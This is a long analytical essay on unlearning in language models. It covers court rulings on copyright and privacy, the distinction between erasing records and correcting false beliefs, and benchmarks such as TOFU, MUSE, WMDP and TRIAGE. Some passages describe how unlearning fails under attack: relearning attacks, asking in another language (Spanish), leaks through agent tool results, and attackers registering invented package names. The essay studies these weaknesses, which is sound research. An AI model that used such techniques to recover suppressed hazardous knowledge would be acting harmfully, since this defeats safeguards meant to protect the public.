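The court issued separate orders against copies in the model and copies in the outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also held OpenAI liable for damages. A filter would help OpenAI comply only with the order on outputs. By the court's reasoning, a copy in the model is still a copy even if retrieving it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. An unlearning method whose effect disappears when someone compresses the model might therefore also fail to comply.

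Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised that removing training data from a model is hard but left the problem to the provider. The law firm suggests filters, output restrictions, licences, and retraining for later versions. OpenAI had told the court that an order against copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the OpenAI case as still under appeal in August 2026.

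On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an AI music company, over six well-known songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that this dispute concerned melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement. GEMA had used between four and 176 prompts per song to get the outputs it complained of, but the court still found that the model had memorised the songs. It dismissed one claim because users could not reliably get the songs on demand. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, Suno must stop storing the songs "as parameters or other data structures" and stop offering the model in Germany. This ruling was not final either.

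The High Court in London reached a different result a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI for using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. The court held that a model which does not store or reproduce the photographs is not an "infringing copy" under UK law, even if making it involved copying them. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK.

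The Munich ruling on Suno and the London ruling on Getty may conflict less than The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) suggests in calling them directly contradictory. Getty relied on the copying that took place during training and did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. The Munich court could recognise the songs in the model's outputs. A British court might also find a copy if it saw a model reproduce a memorised song, though the Getty ruling does not guarantee this.

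Higher courts may change the German position. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, noted that a Hungarian case then before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, was expected to clarify how EU copyright rules apply to language models.

### What copyright lets a model keep

The German orders do not require record erasure. The court distinguished between copying a song and extracting information from it, such as common phrases, rules of syntax and links between words. Anyone may use that information. A model could therefore comply while keeping everything it had learned from the nine lyrics about how German pop songs rhyme, even though a model retrained without them would have learned slightly less.

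In another respect, the orders require more than record erasure, which covers only the copies listed in the request. Lyrics appear on many websites, and the court noted that repetition is thought to be a main cause of memorisation. To comply, OpenAI would have to deal with every copy that contributed. A song is at least easier to search for than a rumour, because its wording hardly varies.

Reproducing even a short passage can infringe copyright. The chatbot reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" exactly and then made up a verse. It also reproduced 15 words from another song, "Männer". The court held that both answers infringed, even though they surrounded the real lyrics with invented lines.

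Under United States law, an output infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to the protected expression. Bogen and colleagues point out that no algorithm can test for this, because courts use subjective standards that vary by kind of work. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs of the character, such as those taken at Disney World. Removing those photographs might solve the problem, but removing every cartoon mouse would also remove material that nobody owns.

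Suppression has the opposite weakness. A filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole must still have learned about the character. The filter would probably also block parodies, which the law often permits, and other superheroes in red and blue.

A model retrained without a novelist's books can be a sound reference for erasure but poor evidence about copyright infringement. If it still wrote passages like hers, the developer could argue that her books were not the cause. Bogen and colleagues think this argument fails, because other pages in the training data may quote the novels or imitate them closely. Nor would a change in the model's output prove that her books were the cause, since the change might come only from the randomness of training.

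The largest American settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require the company to retrain or delete any model. A judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, along with its copies of them. SKW Schwarz reports that the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, at roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. The authors had not claimed that the models produced infringing text, so the court did not decide whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a book. Such a settlement compensates data owners who want a model to gain nothing from their work, but it does not remove what the model learned from it.

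### False statements about a person

Privacy law covers false information as well as unwanted information. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified and incomplete data completed. For the schoolteacher confused with a fraudster online, erasing the accusation might satisfy Article 5, while Article 16 would support a demand for the correct information.

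Virginia also gives people a right to correction. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer could comply with such a law by replacing the wrong data with the right data and retraining. This would work for an error with one known source, but it may not work if the developer has found only some of the sources.

Some errors have no source in the training data. The EDPB counts inaccurate information as personal data even if a model produced it by statistical inference. If a model that was never trained on the singer's address invents one for her, the false address may still fall under the accuracy rule. In that case, a model that guesses an address after unlearning the real one would break the law even though it matched its reference model perfectly.

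Two complaints by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, show how hard it is to fit such errors into these rules. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. If the model was guessing, there was no false record to erase. A useful remedy would have been to train the model to give the correct date or to answer "I don't know".

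The other complaint, made to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, concerned a private individual. In answer to a Norwegian man, ChatGPT had generated a false story that he had murdered two of his children, mixed with true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, the chatbot could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the falsehood might remain inside the model, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and finetune the model. But if the model had made the story up, its weights may never have contained it, only a general tendency to generate false criminal accusations about people on whom it had little information. A developer would have to change that tendency, because correcting one man's record would not protect other people.

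Defamation law concerns what someone published and what harm it did. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the claim was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages. None of these findings depended on what the model had learned about Walters. A developer could win such a case with prominent warnings and leave the error in place. Even if the claimant won, the usual remedy would be money, and the developer would not have to find out why the model was wrong.

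The OpenAI case in Munich included a claim of this kind. Besides copying, GEMA complained that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. The court dismissed that claim because, according to MME, it did not consider the invented changes a serious infringement of the writers' personality rights. The same answer could therefore be unlawful for the lyrics it reproduced correctly but not for the ones it invented.

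### When nobody is named

The additive rumour does not concern an identifiable person, so the GDPR's accuracy rule does not apply and a worried parent has no right of rectification. The manufacturer might sue for false statements about its product, but such claims usually require proof of fault and of financial loss. They would also depend on someone having a commercial interest in the truth. If a model had learned to treat a false account of how a disease spreads as true, there might be no company to bring a claim.

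The accuracy rule in the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare how accurate their systems are and by what measure. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A chatbot that plans meals would not normally count as high-risk.

Even for a system on the list, accuracy means doing its job well, which it can do while holding a false belief. Suppose a system that ranks emergency patients is right in 95% of 10,000 test cases, and 20 of those cases involve someone who eats the additive. If the rumour made it get all 20 wrong, its declared accuracy would fall only to about 94.8%, and the provider might never notice.

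Article 10 of the same Act comes closer to belief correction. It requires training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. A provider who knew of the rumour would have reason to remove or correct the pages that spread it. But the duty concerns the data, and a model trained on error-free data can still draw the wrong conclusion.

As written, China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI go further, requiring providers to take effective measures to make outputs more accurate and reliable, and training data more truthful and objective. These duties apply whether or not a claim concerns a person, so they could cover the false claim about the additive. But they only require providers to make an effort, and they set no test for whether a model has stopped relying on a false claim. The same rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values",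 which raises the urgent question of who decides what is true.

None of the European and American rules described here clearly requires a developer to correct what an ordinary chatbot has learned about the additive, or to stop it from leaving the additive out of meal plans. The developer may still have good commercial reasons to correct the rumour.

| Duty | Object | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
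| Erasure under the GDPR | Data about a person, in files and possibly in weights | Deletion; reliable suppression may sometimes be enough | Whether anyone could obtain the data by reasonably likely means |
| Deletion under California's privacy act | Information collected from the consumer, including in AI systems that can output it | Deletion, subject to exceptions | Whether the business or its AI system still holds the information |
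| US orders to destroy models | Models built on improperly used data | Destruction of the model | Confirmation that the company deleted it |
| Copyright in the Munich rulings | Protected expression in weights and in outputs | An end to both kinds of copy, and damages | Recognisable passages in response to simple prompts |
| Copyright in the London ruling | A copy stored in the model | None if the model stores no copy | Whether the weights store or reproduce the work |
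| *Bartz* settlement | Pirated book files | Payment and destruction of the files | Confirmation that the company destroyed them |
| Accuracy and rectification under the GDPR | False or incomplete data about a person | Erasure, correction or completion | The system's statements compared with the facts |
| US defamation law | A published false statement that harms someone's reputation | Usually damages | What a reader would believe, fault and harm |
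| Accuracy under the EU AI Act | Performance of a high-risk system | Changes to the system until it meets the required level | Declared accuracy figures and test results |
| Accuracy under China's interim rules | Training data and outputs on any subject | Effective measures to improve them | The steps the provider took |

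## The argument for separate goals, and cases that fall between them

The differences in reference models, attackers and legal duties suggest an argument that erasure and correction are separate goals. It has three premises:

1. Three things fix a goal for changing a model: the reference model, the adversary the change must withstand, and the duty it serves.
2. Record erasure and belief correction differ in all three.
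3. A method or score tuned to one goal can therefore fail the other.

If the premises hold, a developer has to choose a goal before choosing a method, and a claim of successful "unlearning" means little unless its author names the goal.

### Testing the premises

The first premise gives too much weight to the adversary and the duty. If the singer moved from Germany to California, a different law would apply, but the target would still be a model that never saw the choir's page. A developer who publishes the weights faces stronger attackers than one who runs a website, which affects how closely the model must match the reference but doesn't change the reference. The premise still holds in a weaker form, in which two tasks have different goals if their reference models differ, whatever else they share.

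The second premise is usually true of the reference model, but not always. Suppose a developer accidentally trains a model on ten false pages about a well-known fact and later finds all ten. A model retrained without them would give the right answer, because thousands of other pages state it. Erasing the pages and correcting the belief would therefore produce almost the same model. The two goals more often share adversaries and legal duties. A persistent user can threaten either goal, and under the GDPR's accuracy rule, a developer can either erase or rectify inaccurate personal data.

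The third premise is only that failure can happen, so one example in each direction is enough to support it. REM, the method tested on image classifiers, removed corruption from images that were still in the training data, which helps correction but fails at erasure. Retraining without 100 of the 1,000 rumour pages achieves erasure but fails at correction.

Scores can be misleading in the same way. Yoon and colleagues point out that many tests reward a model for sharing fewer words with the original answer. A model that refuses every question can get the best possible score, zero, while a model retrained without the data may score worse because its answers are still partly right. This measure would be even less suitable for correction. "The additive does not cause kidney disease" contains four of the five words in "the additive causes kidney disease", so a correct denial would be scored as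 a failure to forget.

### One formula, three datasets

One objection is that both goals ask for a model that matches one trained on a changed dataset, so they are one goal applied to different data. As before, let D be the training data, F the listed examples, and C all the examples of a concept. Let E be the false examples, and T the true examples someone writes to replace them.

| Goal | Reference model | Change to the data |
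|---|---|---|
| Record erasure | Train(D \ F) | Remove the listed examples |
| Concept removal | Train(D \ C) | Remove all relevant examples, listed or not |
| Belief correction | Train((D \ E) ∪ T) | Replace false examples with true ones |

In the earlier page-counting example, replacing false pages lowers the probability of a false answer more than deleting them does. Deleting 100 of the 1,000 false pages and keeping the 250 correct ones lowered it from 80% to 78%. Replacing those 100 with correct pages would lower it to 900/1,250, or 72%. To get it below 50%, the developer would have to delete more than 750 false pages or replace more than 375. Replacement takes fewer pages because each one removes a false page and adds a correct one.

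The objection is right that the (ε, δ) inequality can compare a changed model with any of the three references. But the inequality fits almost any aim. A rival manufacturer could use it to ask for a model that matches one trained on twice as many rumour pages. Two goals can therefore share the formula and still differ, as correcting a rumour and spreading it do, because the goal depends on the dataset used to train the reference model.

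Belief correction also requires more choices than the other two. Listing F is enough to determine the dataset for record erasure, but listing C takes judgment. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Once someone has answered such questions, the dataset for belief correction is determined too.

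But a complete list of false pages does not determine what should replace them. A forum post that blames the additive for kidney disease could be replaced by one saying that the additive is safe, one explaining why kidney patients eat more of it, or one about something else. This is the problem of many possible worlds again, and each choice would produce a different model.

Replacing every false page with a correct one would defeat the purpose, because the model would never read the rumour and could not recognise it when a parent repeated it. T therefore needs some pages that quote the rumour and refute it, but the original data doesn't determine how many. A developer can still publish T and use a model trained on it as the reference. Other people could then check whether the corrected model matches T's account of the truth, and argue separately about whether that account is right.

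### Whether correction has to include forgetting

Under the Levi identity, correction is forgetting followed by learning, so the two goals might be parts of one process.

Logic requires that order to avoid a contradiction, but a language model can state the rumour in one conversation and the truth in another and still work. Learning the truth also makes the falsehood somewhat less likely, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the others. This effect may not extend to other questions, and most of the models in *OFFSIDE* could still produce rumours after learning the correct facts. So a model can learn the truth without a separate forgetting step, but it may keep the falsehood as well.

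*Forgetting before Learning* (2023) describes a method that follows Levi's order anyway. It finetunes a model on the old fact, treats the resulting change in the weights as a representation of that fact, and subtracts the change from the original model before teaching the new fact. The subtraction makes sense only if the model had learned the old fact. If it hadn't, subtracting the change may damage ordinary knowledge.

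In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that removal helps. They trained two coding models to stop recommending software packages that do not exist, using NPO to make invented names less likely and ordinary training to make real names more likely. They also tried each part alone. The figures are the percentage of recommended names that were invented.

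| Training | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 16 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Reinforcing real names | 12.1% | 24.1% |
| Suppressing invented names | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| Both | 2.6% | 6.1% |

On the smaller model, suppressing the wrong answers and reinforcing the right ones worked about equally well alone, and far better together. On the larger model, nearly all of the improvement came from suppression. Reinforcing the right answers was not a substitute for removing the wrong ones on either model. This may not apply to a belief like the rumour, because these models could already produce the real names. The method also applied both parts at the same time, so the result does not support forgetting first.

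Even when correction includes forgetting, it is a different kind from the one the singer asks for. The developer in the additive case needs the model to stop asserting a claim. If the model stopped asserting it but could still recite the forum posts word for word, the developer would have completed the forgetting that correction requires but done little toward erasure.

### Whether two goals are enough

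A different objection is that two goals are too few. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that unlearning is a family of problems and that each needs its own training objective. They studied how to remove dangerous knowledge and reduce toxic language in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The modified version of RMU they used for dangerous knowledge reduced toxic output by only 2% to 3%, compared with 6% to 24% for an objective designed for toxicity.

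To design that objective, they trained linear probes to detect toxic text at several layers, the successive stages of a model's computation. In the model they examined most closely, the direction that signalled toxicity changed a great deal from layer to layer. They therefore trained each model at nine layers so that its activations on toxic text aligned less with each layer's toxic direction.

On a score that combines reduced toxicity with general knowledge, the new objective raised one model from 0.34 to 0.43 but the other three by only 0.02 or 0.03. On the equivalent measure, the method for dangerous knowledge lowered the first model's score from 0.29 to 0.00.

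This is evidence that different targets need different methods, but not that they need different kinds of reference model, since both tasks could aim to match a model trained without the unwanted material. That reference seems wrong for toxicity, though, because a model that had never read an insult could not recognise one, so moderators couldn't use it. Most people probably want a model that recognises toxic language but doesn't produce it, which makes toxicity more like the rumour or a backdoor than like the address. There may be a good case for adding the goal of changing what a model is disposed to do.

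How closely a target is connected to the rest of a model's knowledge also matters. Unlearning seems better suited to rare facts than to general capabilities, because most capabilities have good and bad uses. Writing secure code requires knowing how attackers break in, and someone who knows how to comfort a person in distress also knows a good deal about manipulating one.

Connected facts cause a similar problem. If the model has learned from other pages that the singer lives above the village bakery, and that the bakery is on Mill Lane, it can work out her street even after forgetting the choir's page. The developer could remove one of the facts about the bakery, but that takes away harmless knowledge. Weakening the model's reasoning in general would cripple the model. Trying to block this one inference is likely to produce a shallow change that people could get around by rewording the question.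 The problem grows as models get better at combining facts.

These points do not add more goals so much as a second distinction, which cuts across the one between erasing and correcting.

| | Isolated target | Connected target |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | The singer's address, found on one page | A skill learned from another company's mathematical solutions |
| Correct | The year the additive was introduced | The belief that the additive causes kidney disease |

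Isolated targets are easier in both rows. A developer can use a request's column to help predict how hard it will be, and its row to determine what would count as fulfilling it.

### An accusation and an old fact

Some requests do not fit neatly into either row. One concerns the schoolteacher whom several websites confuse with a convicted fraudster of the same name. Record erasure would aim for a model that had never trained on those websites. But that model would still have trained on accurate reports about the fraudster, and might confuse the two men on its own. It could then repeat the accusation even though the erasure had fully succeeded.

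The teacher therefore needs a correction that keeps the two men apart, although the model should still not raise the accusation unprompted.

Triantafillou and colleagues list outdated examples alongside mislabelled ones as data whose influence a developer might remove. Removing a mislabelled photograph of a cat makes sense because the model learns what cats look like from other photographs. An outdated page is different because it was true when someone wrote it.

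An outdated fact may not need to be removed. Suppose a food agency cut the permitted dose of the additive from 10 milligrams to 5 last year. A model retrained without the old pages might know the new limit, but it could not explain why a ten-year-old label gives the higher one. If few pages mention the change, it might not know either limit. A better target is a model that connects each limit with its date. The old pages contain no errors to replace, so the best reference may be a model trained on all of D plus some pages that report the change.

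### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, models already trained on it may keep repeating its findings. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether unlearning could remove scientific claims, including 141 from 91 retracted papers. They chose papers from Dolma, a public collection of training text, so they could be fairly confident the models had seen them.

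A language model extracted the claims and wrote questions about each in four formats, including multiple choice and true or false. The researchers divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. They applied unlearning to the first set and tested the models on both. The percentages of exactly correct answers for retracted papers were as follows.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Reworded questions | General exam |
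|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (7 billion weights), before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| OLMo, NPO with a retain set | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama (8 billion weights), before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama, NPO with a retain set | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the questions used for unlearning. The gradient-difference results in the table fit that conclusion. But when they swapped the two sets, gradient difference on OLMo lowered accuracy on the questions not used for unlearning from 87.9% to 54.9%. On Llama, NPO affected the reworded questions even more than the original ones, though it also lowered the general exam score by about 14 percentage points.

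The 12.8% score is suspiciously low, because the sample questions mostly offer two to four possible answers, and a model that knew nothing should get at least a quarter right by guessing. This model may have learned to avoid the stored answers or lost the ability to answer in the expected form. Either way, it doesn't behave like a model that never read the papers, so its low score is poor evidence of record erasure. The study had no retrained model for comparison, and such a model might still have learned the retracted claims from other papers that cited them.

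The scores are even less useful for measuring correction, because any wrong answer counts as forgetting. Suppose a retracted paper reported that a drug lowers blood pressure. An answer that the drug raises blood pressure would score as well as an explanation of the retraction.

A retraction does not prove that a paper's claim is false. Journals retract some papers for plagiarism, for instance, which leaves open whether the findings are true. The model should stop using the paper as evidence and, unless other studies settle the question, take no position on the claim. In AGM terms, this is contraction, since the model gives up the claim without accepting its negation. The model should also know about the retraction so that it can warn someone who cites the paper, but a true-or-false question does not allow that answer.

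### Harry Potter, British actor

An early experiment shows how a single answer can meet one definition of unlearning but not another. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to approximate a model retrained without the Harry Potter books. They finetuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model for about one GPU-hour, whereas its original training had taken 184,000 GPU-hours.

Their method estimates what a model that had never read the books would write next. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. For each possible next token, they then compared the two models' scores:

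generic score = original score − 5 × (rise in the copy's score, or zero if it did not rise).

Suppose that after "Harry went back to class and saw", the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "a" a score of 7, while the copy gives them 12 and 6. The generic score is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 for "Ron" and still 7 for "a", so "a" becomes the preferred continuation.

This did not work well enough alone, so they also replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms in the text with generic ones, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and collected the original model's predictions on the altered version. They combined the two sets of predictions and finetuned the model to produce the combined predictions on the real text. When they asked the finetuned model who Harry Potter was, it replied that he was a British actor, writer and director.

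This answer fails the goal Eldan and Russinovich had set. A model trained without the books would still have been trained on film reviews and encyclopedia articles, and would identify Harry Potter as a fictional wizard. They acknowledged that their method might also remove such material, and suggested teaching it to the model again. The answer could be a success as concept removal, because a model whose training data never included the name might well describe him as an actor. It fails as belief correction, because the method replaced a truth with a falsehood. Researchers also classify the experiment differently. Triantafillou and colleagues list it as removing the influence of specified texts, and Yoon and colleagues list it as knowledge editing.

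Later tests also showed that much of the knowledge was still there. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that the model's continuations of Harry Potter text showed 77% less familiarity with the books by the original measure. But the model answered trivia questions about as well as before, and linear probes could find the right answers to easy questions in its activations as accurately as in the original model's. It had also become less familiar with related subjects, such as English mythology. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) searched automatically for leaks in the same test case and compared unlearned models with one that had not trained on the books.

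Eldan and Russinovich thought the books' many distinctive names had probably helped their method, and they were unsure whether it would work on ideas or cultural perspectives in non-fiction. A rumour about food and health told in ordinary words would contain little for the method to replace.

### Packages that do not exist

A coding model sometimes tells a programmer to install a package that sounds plausible but does not exist. An attacker who notices can register the name and publish malicious software under it, which later users of the model may install. Because the model invented the name, there may be nothing in the training data to erase.

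If the model made the name up, it may not appear on any training page. In that case the forget set F is empty and Train(D \ F) is the same as Train(D), so doing nothing would count as perfect record erasure.

A developer cannot list the invented package names in advance either, because they depend on the prompt and change during training. Spracklen and colleagues therefore built a procedure that looks for them as the model trains. It samples answers from the model, checks each package name against a saved copy of the Python package index, and trains on the results. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of sampling, the model rewords the prompt and the search continues.

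On 40 prompts kept out of training, the full method cut the rate of invented names by 88% on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one. Average scores on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6% on the smaller model and fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on the larger one.

This task is closer to belief correction than to erasure, because success depends on which packages really exist. But as in the noyb complaint about the invented murder story, the developer is changing a general tendency to make things up, and there may be no particular false belief to replace.

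The package index makes it unusually easy to check whether a package exists, but an attacker can change the index by registering an invented name. If the developer then updates the saved index, the procedure will start training the model to recommend malicious software. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the saved index for such registrations before using it. Record erasure does not have this weakness, because nobody can later change what a model was trained on.

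## Whether one set of benchmarks can serve both goals

Most researchers test a new unlearning method on an existing benchmark, so the benchmark determines what counts as forgetting. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) names TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the popular choices. All three date from 2024, as does a fourth benchmark, RWKU. None of the four was designed to measure belief correction, and only some of their scores measure record erasure.

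### What the 2024 benchmarks reward

TOFU comes closest to the singer's case. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and finetuned models on the full set. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is a model finetuned only on the remaining authors.

The main score depends on a truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with all probabilities adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model and the reference model. A p-value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models.

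In Maini and colleagues' tests, none of the four methods scored above 0.05 when forgetting two authors. A higher value would have been modest evidence of success, because two authors provide 40 questions and a real difference can go undetected in a sample that small.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of their six criteria protect the owner of the data: the model should not continue passages word for word, answer questions about them, or show signs of having trained on them. The other three protect the developer, who wants the model to stay useful and to cope with large requests and with one request after another. Only one of the eight methods they tested avoided severe privacy leakage, which they define as

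(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.1 scores −0.8 and one with 0.9 scores +0.8. The target is zero, so both models fail.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives an unlearning method only the model and a famous person's name, on the grounds that a developer usually cannot find every page about someone. The method can have the model write passages about the person and use those as its forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about 200 people, many worded to trick the model into answering, and 11,379 questions about closely related subjects that the model should still know.

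*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests models for dangerous knowledge, using 4,157 multiple-choice questions collected from experts in biological, chemical and computer security. To avoid publishing instructions for attackers, the questions cover knowledge closely related to the real hazards. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's accuracy on these questions falls towards the 25% expected from guessing and its scores on general tests hold up.

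| Benchmark | What the method receives | What counts as forgetting | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions and answers about the chosen authors, and about the others | Truth ratios like those of the reference model | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or novels to forget, and related text to keep | Low overlap with the text and the facts, and no sign of membership | Only for membership |
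| RWKU | A name | Wrong answers about the person, and high loss on passages about them | No |
| WMDP | Scientific papers and code to forget, and general text to keep | Low accuracy on the hazardous questions | No |

By these definitions, TOFU measures record erasure, MUSE partly measures it, and RWKU and WMDP are closer to measuring concept removal. Yoon and colleagues would say these last two benchmarks test suppression. They also point out that several later papers use TOFU without its reference model and check only whether the old answers have gone, which makes it a test of suppression too.

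None of the four forget sets was built around mistakes, so a method has nothing to correct. A true answer does not improve a method's forgetting score.

### What later suites have added

Much of the later work tests for damage and leaks that the 2024 tests miss. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extended WMDP with 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, all close in subject to the hazardous ones. After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score on a general exam fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but its score on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. A language model wrote both sets of safe questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set.

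The same researchers attacked the unlearned models in several ways and recorded the most successful attack. On an 8-billion-weight model, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, had both cut accuracy on hazardous biology to about 25%. The attacks raised it to 60% for SimNPO but only to 28% for RMU. Diamant and colleagues took this to mean that RMU forgets more robustly. But that RMU model also got only 26% of the safe biology questions right, and its general exam score had fallen from 60% to 40%. It may have resisted the attacks because it could no longer answer biology questions at all.

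Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, combined the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks in one software framework and tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on facts about TOFU authors, presented in various ways, and 30 similar models without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the models that have the knowledge. When one model was picked at random from each group, ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, ranked the two correctly only 79% of the time. One reason is that an answer can share many words with the correct one and still be wrong.

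Other additions change how the tester asks about a fact. Qian and colleagues wrote questions that reach a forgotten fact through six patterns of reasoning. One asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. Their score is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removes. On an 8-billion-weight model, NPO removed 72% of that accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that require rejecting a claim because its consequence is false. RMU removed 22% on direct questions but 88% on questions about what several subjects have in common.

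These results show that a few direct questions are a poor test of what a model can still work out. They do not show that record erasure failed, because the comparison is with the original model instead of a retrained one. Indirect questions would be more useful for testing belief correction, which has to change the answers to those questions too.

The language of the question can matter too. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, found that a model unlearned with NPO produced gibberish when asked about hazardous biology in English but revealed the same knowledge in Spanish.

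In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that can use tools and search stored documents. They looked for a secret in six places, including the agent's reasoning, the results its tools return and its final answer. In one case, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the answer but left it in the tool's result. When the secret was in the prompt or in the document store, agents leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries. TOFU and MUSE would report no leak in these cases because they test only what is in the weights.

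For the singer, this is a reason to test the whole product. It is weaker evidence about unlearning methods, which cannot be expected to delete a document from a store. But Yu and colleagues also put secrets in the weights, and found that none of 20 published methods for changing weights demonstrably removed them.

One criticism of TOFU is that a model that refuses to answer gets a high score. This is fair for papers that leave out TOFU's reference model, but not for TOFU's original score, because a model can refuse to answer and still assign the right answer a far higher probability than the wrong ones.

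Benchmarks for models that handle images have similar problems. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) criticises them for testing on the examples used for unlearning, relying on facts taught specially for the test, and running every method with the same settings.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The tests so far look at what a model says. TRIAGE, which Ataee and Triantafillou introduced in September 2026, looks at how unlearning changes the model internally. Its main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, starts with a text and asks how sensitive the model's loss on that text is to each weight. To find this, it takes the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over the text. If F is the list of these sensitivities before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards, the shift is

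‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%,

where ‖F‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in F. For a model with two weights, sensitivities of 3 and 4 that became 3 and 3.5 would give a shift of 0.5/5, or 10%. A second measure, CHess, does the same with curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes.

Ataee and Triantafillou calculate the shift on three kinds of text. Forget text covers the target, adjacent text covers safe material from the same field, and generic text comes from Wikipedia. They then use CoFi to sort each unlearned model into one of four classes, applying the rules in the order shown. The examples come from WMDP and an 8-billion-parameter model.

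| Class | Rule | Example | Shift on forget, adjacent and generic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Every shift is below 1.5% | Align-then-Unlearn | 0.03%, 0.03%, 0.21% |
| Globally destructive | The generic shift is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent | 4.17%, 6.86%, 15.26% |
| Partially localised | The forget shift is larger than the adjacent shift | RMU | 7.05%, 6.04%, 0.24% |
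| Collateral dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift | DPO | 7.60%, 17.82%, 0.22% |

The DPO model changed more than twice as much on adjacent text about safe biology and computer security as on the text it was meant to forget. Testing it only on forget and generic text would have made the change look well targeted.

The line between the last two classes is less firm. RMU was the only one of the 12 methods classed as partially localised here, and the margins of error on its forget and adjacent shifts overlap. A close variant, Adaptive-RMU, fell into the other class by 0.19 percentage points.

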